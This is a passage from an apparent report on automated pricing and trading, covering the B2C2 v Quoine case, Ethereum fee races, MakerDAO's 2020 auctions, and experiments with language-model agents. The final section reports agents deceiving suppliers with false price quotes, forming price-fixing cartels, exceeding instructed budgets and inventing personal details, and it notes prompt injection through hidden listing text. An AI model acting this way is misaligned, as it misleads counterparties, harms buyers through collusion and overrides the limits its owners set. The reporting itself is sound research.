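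Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had put on its website four weeks before the trades, which said Quoine could cancel a trade that "took effect based on an aberrant value." Thorley found that the statement did not apply because Quoine had not told customers that it changed their contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in February 2020. Its majority added that the statement would not have covered these trades anyway, because B2C2's software had offered exactly the price Boonen had programmed.

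The two courts disagreed about the trust. Thorley held that customers' bitcoin belonged to them and that Quoine looked after it, mainly because Quoine kept it separate from its own trading assets. The Court of Appeal overturned this. Lozada had testified that the bitcoin in storage did not have to match the balances in customers' accounts and that Quoine bought more when it needed to. The court thought this arrangement was closer to a bank deposit, where the bank owes its customers money but does not hold particular notes for them.

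B2C2 lost its trust claim but still won the case, because Quoine owed it the proceeds under their contract. A trust would matter more if an exchange went bankrupt, since creditors generally cannot claim assets that the exchange holds on trust for others. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether bitcoin is property that anyone can hold on trust.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

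Quoine's main defense was that the borrowers had bought the ether by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. In *Digilandmall.com*, a 2005 Singapore case, a website had listed a $3,854 printer at $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers. The buyers who sued to get theirs lost because they had known the price was wrong.

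Singapore courts can also cancel a contract under equity, a more flexible body of law concerned with fairness. They can do this even if the other side didn't know about the mistake, as long as it should have known and also behaved improperly.

Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what time. Quoine suggested imagining that B2C2 and the borrowers had met on a trading floor that night, where nobody would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin. Thorley and the appeal court's majority rejected this comparison as artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs.

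Thorley compared trading software to a kitchen blender, which has no intentions of its own. He reasoned that a court should determine why a program acts as it does by asking what its programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant part. He limited this rule to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. He expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own."

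The appeal court's majority also looked to the programmer but considered what he knew at any time up to when the contract was made. This approach covers an owner who learns of a fault and leaves a program running to profit from it. The law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that it departs somewhat from the trial judge's approach. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his preset price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

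The evidence did not show this. Boonen knew that the order book might empty, but he thought a trade at the preset price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. Nothing suggested that he had planned to profit from forced liquidations. Thorley called his programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority accepted that finding.

The majority also thought the borrowers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because it was about the exchange rather than the price. The borrowers had expected the exchange either to work properly or to stop trading when something failed. The price was exactly what the two programs had been designed to produce. Thorley had treated the mistake as one about the price.

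The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that it was unrealistic to credit a past programmer with knowledge of a future mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that the programmer would need to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact failure. This answers their objection, but the test can favour a less careful programmer. It helped B2C2 that Boonen had not thought much about when anyone would pay his preset price. A programmer who worked out that only a malfunction could lead to such a sale, and kept the price anyway, would have been in a weaker position. A court can still consider what a reasonable programmer should have known, but it must also find improper conduct before it cancels the trade.

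### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, one of the five appeal judges, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term and that the contracts were not automatically void, but he thought equity allowed the court to set them aside. His test was what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have believed if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Mance thought any trader would have realized at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, and that B2C2's email confirmed this.

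Mance thought the majority's approach required Quoine to prove too much. Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen foresaw this particular failure, which was impossible, or that any sale at 10 bitcoin, at any time, would be a mistake. A court judging a deal between people would look at the market at the time. If a seller quoted a price per pound when it meant per piece, for example, a buyer who knew the market would recognize the error. Mance thought computers only do work for the people who use them, and he saw no reason to ignore market conditions just because computers had made the deal.

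The majority replied mainly that the parties had agreed to let their programs trade and had not reserved a right to review the results. Certainty is especially important to a market maker, which may already have made offsetting trades elsewhere by the time an exchange cancels the original one, as B2C2 had by selling on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that equity could refuse to cancel a trade when this would harm an innocent third party. Nobody in the case had argued that B2C2's later sales prevented a reversal.

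Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate but harder to apply to smaller errors. Pulsar's liquidation also included purchases of ether at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. A trader might reasonably attribute a price of 0.05 to a thin market and suspect a malfunction at 1, but it is hard to say where between them a court should draw the line. Under the majority's test, courts don't have to draw that line, but they end up enforcing trades that both sides recognized as abnormal the next morning.

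### Damages

B2C2 asked for the bitcoin itself, but Thorley refused because the price had risen substantially since April 2017 and Quoine would have had to buy the coins at the new price. He thought money would be an adequate remedy because B2C2 was a market maker that had started selling the bitcoin at once. He left the amount to a later hearing, which would also consider a clause in Quoine's terms that limited its liability.

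In another ruling later in 2019, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, the trial court dealt with legal costs, an interim payment of damages and whether to postpone the full assessment until after the appeal. The Court of Appeal then confirmed that Quoine was liable for breach of contract but did not set the damages.

If Quoine had not canceled the trades, the borrowers would have owed the missing bitcoin, although the Court of Appeal recognized that they might have had a claim against Quoine. Canceling the trades relieved the borrowers of that debt and made Quoine itself liable to B2C2.

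## Bidding bots on Ethereum: fee races and auctions won for nothing

In 2017, Quoine's software paid 10 bitcoin for each ether because its market had run out of cheaper sellers. In March 2020, bots on Ethereum, the network on which ether circulates, won ether at auction for nothing because hardly any rivals could get a bid through, partly due to high transaction fees. Trading bots had already been outbidding each other on these fees for years to get their transactions processed sooner.

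### How a higher fee buys an earlier place

After a user broadcasts an Ethereum transaction, it waits in a public queue, the mempool, until somebody adds it to a block, a batch of transactions that the network processes in order. Until 2022, miners assembled the blocks, and new ones came at unpredictable intervals that averaged about 15 seconds.

The sender of each transaction offers a price per unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and miners normally put the transactions with the highest prices first. To move up, a sender can replace a waiting transaction with one that pays more.

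Arbitrage bots compete for these early places. Suppose one trader on a decentralized exchange, which runs as a program on Ethereum, offers to sell a token for 2 ether and another offers to buy it for 3. A bot can make both trades in a single transaction and gain 1 ether, with no risk of completing only one of them. A second bot that sees this transaction waiting can send the same trades with a higher fee. Only the one placed first in the block succeeds. Miners usually include the other one too, because its sender still pays them for the computing work done before it fails.

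### A race for $100

In this invented example, bots A and B both see an arbitrage worth $100. Each bid is the total fee the bot will pay if its trades succeed, and the loser pays 30% of its last bid. A opens at $10 and B at $11. They then take turns raising their own bids by 12.5%, the smallest increase that Ethereum's most common software accepted by default in 2019. The result depends on when the next block arrives.

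| Raises by each bot | A's bid | B's bid | B's result | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $11.00 | +$89.00 | −$3.00 |
| 5 | $18.02 | $19.82 | +$80.18 | −$5.41 |
| 10 | $32.47 | $35.72 | +$64.28 | −$9.74 |
| 15 | $58.52 | $64.37 | +$35.63 | −$17.56 |
| 20 | $105.45 | $116.00 | −$16.00 | −$31.64 |

The loop gain is 1.125. At one bid every 0.4 seconds, two bots would take 16 seconds to make 20 raises each, about as long as the average wait for a block.

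Overture's advertisers could cut their bids when first place became too expensive, but a bot in a fee race can only raise its bid or stop, so it can have a reason to bid more than the prize is worth. When A bids $93.73, B's last bid is $91.65, and losing would cost B $27.50. If B raises its bid to $103.11 and wins the $100 prize, it loses only $3.11. If no block arrives, the bots keep raising their bids until A bids $133.46 and B does better by stopping. A then loses $33.46 and B loses $39.15.

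### 85 bids in 14 seconds

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) named these races priority gas auctions and recorded them for nine months. The blockchain keeps only the bids that end up in a block, so the researchers ran six modified Ethereum nodes in several data centers to catch the rest. They logged over 700 million sightings of transactions from suspected arbitrage bots. Races took place every few hours, mostly between two bots.

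One race began on 15 November 2018, when somebody offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Filling the order was worth 0.79 ether, or $267. Two bots placed 42 and 43 bids for it in under 14 seconds, starting at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. The winning bot bid 134.02 gwei after 4.9 seconds, paid $5.13 in fees and kept about $262. The losing bot's failed transaction, at 133.76 gwei, cost it about $1.52.

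In the bids printed in the paper, the losing bot always bid 25 gwei multiplied by a power of 1.15, so it raised its price by 15% each time, whatever its rival did. After its opening bid, the winning bot always bid 0.2% above a step on that schedule. The researchers' nodes twice received the winner's bid before the loser's matching one, so the winner either had a faster connection than the researchers or had worked out the schedule. The loser's price doubled about every 1.4 seconds, compared with every 2.9 days for the $23.7 million textbook.

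Both bots kept bidding for more than eight seconds after the winning bid, presumably because they had not yet received the new block showing which bids the miner had taken. The loser's final bid was 8,856 gwei. If its trades had used as much gas as the winner's, winning at that bid would have cost $339, or $72 more than the prize. Losing with its previous bid would have cost $87, so the last raise made sense, but another would not have. The bot may have been programmed to stop at that point, or it may have stopped because it received the new block.

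Daian and colleagues found at least $6 million of these guaranteed arbitrage profits, counting only some exchanges. Winners kept a median of 65% after fees, although most faced no competition. In contested races the winner still kept more than half on average, but in many of them the winner kept almost nothing. These fees exclude the cost of failed transactions, so the bots' real profits were lower.

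### When bots raise and when they hold back

Daian and colleagues call the loser's method in the Free Coin race blind raising, in which a bot raises its own bid without regard to its rival's. The opposite method is counterbidding, in which a bot waits for a rival's bid and then beats it by a small amount. Blind raising can work against a counterbidder with a slow connection. If a rival's bids take half a second to reach the counterbidder, and the rival raises every 0.3 seconds, the counterbidder is always responding to a bid that is already out of date.

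In the cooperative strategy that Daian and colleagues describe, two bots slow the bidding by taking turns and always raising by the minimum. Both gain if the price rises slowly, because a block may arrive at any moment and end the auction. If one bot bids early or too much, the other immediately bids so high that neither can profit. Daian and colleagues showed that neither bot gains by breaking this pattern when bids come every 0.4 seconds and take 0.1 seconds to arrive, which is roughly what they measured. With longer delays, a bot could break the pattern and win before its rival detected the change.

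Over the months of observation, most bots came to raise their bids by 12.5% or 15%. The researchers read this as a move toward partial cooperation, since fully cooperating bots would not need to bid against each other at all. It is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because a purely selfish counterbidder would also choose the smallest allowed raise in most rounds.

The fees went to miners, who could also have made the trades themselves. Daian and colleagues introduced the term miner extractable value (MEV) for everything a miner can gain by choosing and ordering transactions. One block contained an arbitrage worth 101.6 ether, when the standard block reward was 3 ether. The researchers warned that sums like this could pay for an attack in which miners rewrite past blocks to take the profits.

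### How MakerDAO sold its borrowers' collateral

Bots also bid in auctions run by MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum. Borrowers lock ether in a "vault" and receive Dai, a currency meant to be worth one dollar. If the ether's value falls below 150% of the debt, anyone can trigger a liquidation. MakerDAO then auctions the ether, and bots known as keepers bid for it in Dai.

*Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) describes an auction with two phases. Suppose a borrower owes 4,000 Dai against 50 ether, and ether drops to $115. The auction has to raise 4,520 Dai, which is the debt plus a 13% penalty. In the first phase, the bidders, called keepers, raise their bids to that amount. In the second, they compete by accepting less ether for it. If the winner accepts 40 ether, the borrower gets the other 10 back.

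If the only bid is zero, the winner gets all 50 ether and the borrower gets none back. The 4,000 Dai the borrower received are still in circulation, but no collateral backs them.

In March 2020 a MakerDAO auction closed if nobody beat the last bid within 10 minutes. CoinDesk reports that borrowers later asked why MakerDAO had cut this period from three days.

### The auctions of 12 March 2020

Ether lost 43% of its value on 12 March 2020, during the market panic over COVID-19. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, reconstructed the auctions hour by hour from blockchain records. The last two rows of the table come from reports on MakerDAO's later sale of new tokens.

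| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March, around noon | Ether drops sharply and mass liquidations begin |
| 3 to 4 p.m. | Almost 800 auctions end, at least three-quarters of them at close to zero |
| 5 to 11 p.m. | Prices recover to more reasonable levels |
| 13 March, 1 to 2 a.m. | At least half of the auctions end at close to zero again |
| 6 a.m. | Most of the liquidations are over |
| 19 March | MakerDAO begins selling new tokens to cover the shortfall |
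| 29 March | It has raised 5.3 million Dai |

MakerDAO's official post-mortem, *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), counted 4,447 auctions and about 1,200 liquidated vaults. *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday*, by the mempool-monitoring company Blocknative, counted 3,994 auctions and found that bids of zero won 1,462 of them. Those 1,462 auctions gave away ether worth $8.32 million in about 12 hours. Kjaeer counted 4,094 ether auctions over the two days, and only 29.6% of them raised enough to cover the debt and penalty.

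MakerDAO put its shortfall at more than 5.4 million Dai. Adding the 13% penalty gives about 6.1 million, so borrowers should have got back roughly $2.2 million of the lost ether. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* gives a similar estimate, saying they received up to $2.5 million less than they might have if the auctions had worked.

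### Why the other keepers stopped bidding

There were only four keepers. According to MakerDAO's post-mortem, the Maker Foundation, which supported the system's development, ran one of them, but network congestion kept that keeper from bidding for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, and the other two submitted bids of zero Dai.

Congestion began when traders and bots rushed to react to the crash. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports that the average gas price reached almost 80 gwei that day, more than six times its previous level, and about 200 in the worst hour. The congestion also held up updates to MakerDAO's price feed, which showed ether at $166 when the market price was around $130. When an update finally arrived, the reported price fell by over 20% at once, and many vaults became eligible for liquidation at the same time.

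A keeper that offered a low fee could then lose its ability to bid. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and processes them in order. Overloaded computers deleted the waiting transactions with the lowest fees, and if a keeper's transaction 50 was deleted, transactions 51 and 52 could not proceed, however high their fees. Kjaeer found that MakerDAO's standard keeper software had no proper strategy for setting gas prices. Its developers added a better one on 13 March.

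Blocknative traced this in auction 1866. A bot submitted a zero bid at 15:59:50 UTC with a gas price of 200 gwei, and the bid reached the blockchain 26 seconds later. Another keeper submitted a real bid at 450 gwei at 16:08:01, with about two minutes left, but an earlier deleted transaction blocked it. The keeper tried again at 4,500 gwei at 16:15:31, but the auction was already over, and the higher fee could not have gotten a blocked bid through anyway.

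The shortage of Dai reinforced itself. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) explains that borrowers had to buy Dai to reduce their debts, which drove up its price for the next borrower. Dai traded as high as $1.126. Keepers also needed Dai to bid, and each bid locked up their Dai until somebody outbid them or the auction ended.

Blocknative argues that somebody caused the congestion deliberately. It found more than 20 accounts that kept resubmitting transactions at fees too low for any miner to accept. One account replaced a single transaction 418 times in under an hour. This traffic started at 09:00 UTC, hours before the worst of the auctions, and probably added to the congestion. But Blocknative did not connect the accounts to the zero bidders, and it acknowledged that the pattern might come from backrunning, a trading technique in which a bot tries to place its transaction directly after somebody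 else's. MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. A bot could also profit from the congestion without causing it, since a zero bid costs almost nothing.

### Longer auctions and new money

The zero bids stopped winning once keepers found more Dai and got their bids through again. Holders of MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, also extended the bidding period from 10 minutes to six hours and raised the maximum lot size from 50 to 500 ether, so that keepers had fewer auctions to follow. Kjaeer found that all 356 ether auctions from 17 March to 17 November covered their debts.

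Six-hour auctions locked up keepers' Dai for longer, which could have caused another shortage. In August 2020 MakerDAO therefore limited the debt under auction at any one time to 20 million Dai. The limit was never reached during Kjaeer's study, since the total never exceeded 392,000 Dai.

A later redesign of the auctions stopped zero bids from winning. *StableSims* (2022) describes auctions in which the price starts high, based on MakerDAO's price feed, and falls until a keeper accepts it. If the price drops too far, the auction stops until a keeper restarts it at a new price from the feed, so a lack of bidders delays the sale instead of giving the ether away. The design depends on an accurate price feed, and the feed was one of the things that failed in March 2020.

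MakerDAO covered its shortfall by creating new MKR and selling it for Dai, which reduced every existing holder's share. Bidders in each auction paid 50,000 Dai for up to 250 MKR, according to The Block (2020). MakerDAO had sold 20,980 MKR by 29 March, at an average of about 253 Dai each. The venture capital firm Paradigm won 68% of these auctions.

The borrowers got nothing from this sale. MKR holders later voted on whether to create more tokens to compensate them, and "0% compensation" won with 65%, according to The Defiant's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims*. The voters had an interest in the result because compensation would have diluted their own holdings.

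### Sealed bids replace the fee races

Fee races continued after March 2020 and grew with the number of traders. *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis* announced Flashbots, a new organization to deal with them, whose leaders included Philip Daian. Flashbots objected that the races filled the network with repeated bids and the blocks with failed transactions. In a version of the announcement posted on a research forum, it estimated that removing this waste would let Ethereum process at least 2.4% more.

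Flashbots offered miners modified software that ran a first-price auction with sealed bids. A trader sent a transaction and a bid to miners through a private channel. Other traders could not see either until the block was complete, so their programs no longer had a visible bid to beat. By April 2021, mining pools with more than 84% of Ethereum's computing power had adopted the software, according to Flashbots.

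Sealed bids end the escalation, but in Daian and colleagues' model, two bots that can each bid only once, in secret, still bid almost the full value of the prize. In the $100 race, each would offer about $99, and the miner would get nearly everything. Bots keep more under public bidding because a block can arrive while bids are still low.

The private channel also required trust, whereas in the old races every bot could watch the same queue. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) reports that all the channel's traffic went through a single relay run by Flashbots, and that miners had to pass a Flashbots review to join. *Time to Bribe* (2023) adds that no contract backed Flashbots' promise to keep bids private.

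### Problems with private channels

Ethereum replaced miners with validators in 2022, and most validators now leave block assembly to specialized companies called builders. Most trading has also moved out of public view. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' forum about an attack in March 2026, says that 85% of trades on decentralized exchanges, and 95% of trading volume there, go through private channels.

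This has concentrated power among the builders. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) describes how the market quickly centralized as leading traders began sending their transactions to only one builder. A builder needs these exclusive deals to make a profit because every competitor can use the public transactions. But it attracts such deals only once it has a large market share. The paper argues that success now depends more on these alliances than on better technology. Flashbots had warned at its founding that private deals between large traders and miners could make the market favor insiders.

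Bots can still exploit users who broadcast their trades publicly. On 10 March 2026 a bot "sandwiched" two such users, buying just before their trades and selling just after, so that they paid a worse price. One exchanged 625 USDC, a dollar-backed currency, for 0.2971 ether. At the market price the user would have received about 0.3033 ether, so the loss was around $13, including any trading fee. A tracking site listed the attacker's profit as $2.36 million, which was a calculation error according to the post. Reports of very large profits from such attacks therefore need checking against the trades themselves.

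Hiding the queue can also replace fee races with spam. Base and Optimism, two faster networks built on top of Ethereum, have low fees and no public mempool. Bots there can't see opportunities coming, so they send many speculative transactions in the hope that one will make a profit. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* found that only 6 to 12% of these transactions led to a trade. The rest took up space in blocks, much as failed bids did on Ethereum.

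Some networks are choosing to sell priority by fee. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026), a study of such auctions on Base, notes that members of Arbitrum, a similar network, voted for the same system on 23 September 2026. If bots there can't see each other's waiting bids, the bidding will probably resemble a sealed auction more than the Free Coin race.

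## Experiments in which language models set prices and make deals

Ethereum's bots, like the repricers and autobidders before them, followed rules that somebody had set in advance. A seller can now give the same work to a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, which generates text in response to text. A model with tools to send emails, change prices or place orders is called an agent, and it can handle a sale from start to finish. An agent that can complete a purchase without a person's approval is also an automated buyer.

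### How a language model differs from a fixed rule

Bordeebook's program apparently needed only the price of profnath's copy of the textbook. A language model could also use the rest of the page, where used copies started at $35.54. It could infer that nobody would pay $1.7 million for a new copy, then lower the price or alert its owner. But a model instructed to stay 27% above the other seller might follow that instruction as literally as bordeebook's program did.

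Because a language model takes in so much context, another party can also change its price with words alone. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, describes an example. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competing supplier matched the false quote.

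In another run, the same model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. If a buyer repeated this with one supplier after another, and each matched the quote, the loop gain would be 0.79. A $1.35 soda would drop to $1.07, then 84 cents, then 67 cents, until a supplier refused.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that seemingly harmless phrases in a model's instructions substantially affected how high it set prices. A language model's reaction to a price has no fixed multiplier, so even someone who had read both agents' instructions could not calculate a loop gain from them and would have to run the agents together to see where prices went.

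Language models also cost more to run than formulas. Andon Labs paid $104 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to run a vending machine for a simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so each message cost about two or three cents. At that rate, reconsidering one product's price every 90 seconds would cost $17 to $33 a day, while one repricing vendor charged $249 a month for the same speed. A short pricing query would cost less than a typical message in the simulation, but a seller with thousands of products might still prefer to have a language model choose the rules and a repricer apply them. The repricers could then form the same feedback loops as before.

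### High prices that avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. The researchers found that concerns about price wars were one cause.

An example shows why such a concern can keep prices high. Two sellers charge $10 for an item that costs them $6, and they split 100 buyers a day, so each makes $200. If one cuts its price to $9.99, it sells to all 100 buyers and makes $399 a day until the other responds. If a price war then brings both prices down to $7, each seller makes only $50 a day. By the second day of the war, the seller that started it has lost more than it gained from a day of undercutting. An undercutting repricer makes the cut anyway, but a program that takes the rival's response into account may stay at $10.

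IBM's Q-learning programs learned by trial and error to end price wars early. A language model has less to learn, because its training text already describes price wars and their costs. That may be why high prices appeared so quickly.

Fish and colleagues report that their results extend to auctions, where similar restraint would presumably keep bids low. Two language models bidding this way at Overture might have avoided the rising bids that left one advertiser there with a profit of a cent per click.

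The effect of wording is a problem for regulators because an owner could unknowingly raise prices with an innocent-looking instruction, and a regulator who read the instruction might see nothing wrong with it.

### Price wars and cartels between vending machines

Andon Labs has tested newer models over much longer periods. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. If the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than 10 days in a row, the run ends early.

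In Vending-Bench Arena, competing models run vending machines at the same location, which Andon Labs says leads to price wars. The models can email and trade with each other, but each one's score is its own final balance.

In a price war, these agents can email their rivals to propose a minimum price, and several have done so. A repricer cannot send such a proposal, but it can raise its price and wait for rivals to follow. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models.

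Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

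Fable 5's written reasoning shows how undercutting could lead to one of these proposals. It first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation." Later in the same run, it considered an agreement with a competitor because both were "getting squeezed by penny wars," and noted that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization." In another case, it planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It still finished the contest behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

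The agreements were also easy to break. In a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The scoring rewards such undercutting. Suppose three machines sell cans that cost $1 each at an agreed price of $2.50, and split 90 sales a day equally. Each machine makes $45 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.40 and attracts every customer, it makes $126 a day until the others respond.

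By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5's opponents, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, did not collude either. With so few games per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between versions are large. A business that uses a language model could see its pricing change after an upgrade even though its instructions are the same, whereas a repricer's rule stays the same until somebody changes it.

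The table compares average final balances in September, when each model played six games alone and the three played four games together.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three made less money with competitors nearby, either because they charged less or because they shared customers. But they finished with at least 15 times their starting money on average, so a price war can't have wiped out profits for most of the year. Final balances can't show whether prices cycled during the year.

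A simulated year was also long enough for prices to spiral upward, since the textbook's price probably took only about seven weeks to climb. The vending machines had some protection that the textbook lacked, because the models' goal was money in the bank and customers responded to prices. A model that charged $100 for a soda would stop making sales and have a reason to lower its price.

### Buyers that exceed their budgets

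Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over 50 real products, one at a time, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The researchers instructed the buyer to reject any deal above its budget and the seller not to sell below cost. If the agents had neither agreed nor given up after 30 rounds, the negotiation ended without a deal.

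Each of the nine models played both roles, against the other models and against itself. With five budgets for each product, there were 20,250 negotiations. The table shows how often six of the models broke their limits.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
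| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The two weakest negotiators, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, broke their limits most often. But the strongest, o3, exceeded its budget more often than the small GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini completed relatively few deals.

These limits existed only in the models' instructions. A payment system that enforced the buyer's budget as a price ceiling would have stopped every purchase in the table's first column.

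To test whether the agents could walk away, the lowest budget gave the buyer less money than the product cost the seller, so no deal could satisfy both sets of instructions. Qwen2.5-7B still sold below cost in almost 18.5% of these cases. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at any other budget, sometimes did so at this one.

Some buyers with a budget 20% above the retail price paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early, and the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure. With a $1,000 laptop and a $1,200 budget, for example, it might ask for $1,150, and the buyer would accept because the price was within budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake. On average, though, models bargained less when they had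 more to spend. The largest and smallest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points.

Prices did not run away in these negotiations, but some conversations continued after the price had stopped moving. The buyer kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, and neither agent ended the exchange before the 30-round limit. This happened most when the buyer was a weaker model with a low budget, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The extra messages could not change the result and only used up computing time. Without a limit on rounds, two such agents could continue for as long as their owners paid for the computing.

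Zhu and colleagues also measured the financial cost of having the weaker agent. Their baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, and they compared 39 cases that ended in a deal in every pairing. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while weaker sellers received 7 to 14% less. These losses are modest compared with the prices in the textbook and B2C2 cases, but they could add up over many purchases.

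The error rates are approximate because GPT-4o determined from each conversation whether the agents had made a deal and at what price, and it may have misread some. It also estimated the wholesale costs. All nine models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may keep to their limits better.

### Anthropic's office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who had to honor the deals. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, and no person could intervene or approve a purchase.

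Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and these were the deals the employees carried out.

Prices stayed ordinary, with a median of $12 and a mean of about $20 across all four markets. One reason is that haggling tends to bring two prices together, whereas a runaway loop raises both. In the sale of a broken folding bike, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65.

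The agents sometimes bid against each other. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent selling the same ruby in another copy of the market asked $40 and accepted $35.

On average, Opus received $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, though some of that difference could come from the items they traded.

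People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Sellers in a repricing loop have similar difficulty noticing when their bots serve them poorly.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A price limit would not have prevented this, because the mistake was about what he needed. A person would probably have refused the purchase, but the agent had only information from a short interview. Some agents also invented personal details. One claimed it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. In a negotiation over money, a made-up detail like this could affect the other agent's offer.

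Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and that the lack of human involvement is not how it thinks people should use agents. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and at least one asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers. Sellers in an open market would have more reason to exploit a stranger's agent. They could use prompt injection, in which hidden text in a listing or message causes an agent to do something its owner doesn't want.

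### How much applies to real markets

The findings about instructions probably apply most widely. A bot can exceed a budget stated only in its prompt whether the product is cheap or expensive, and small changes in wording could affect prices in real shops as well as simulated ones. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often such failures happen.

The experiments also differ from the runaway cases in who controlled the agents. Andon Labs set up every competitor in the Arena. In Project Deal, the agents represented different people, but Anthropic supplied all of them and wrote their instructions after the interviews. In an open market, each owner could choose a different model and give it private instructions.

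Using the same model on both sides could hide some failures and exaggerate others. If a model tends to overlook certain absurd prices, two copies of it will probably both do so, while a different model might reject them. Two copies may also cooperate more easily. The Arena's mixed groups test this better. In those groups, one model refused to join a cartel, but the others still formed one.

Most of these markets were also small, with two agents in a negotiation and three competitors in the Arena games. None of the experiments included a program that had to buy at any price, as Quoine's liquidation software did in 2017, so they could not have reproduced trades like B2C2's.

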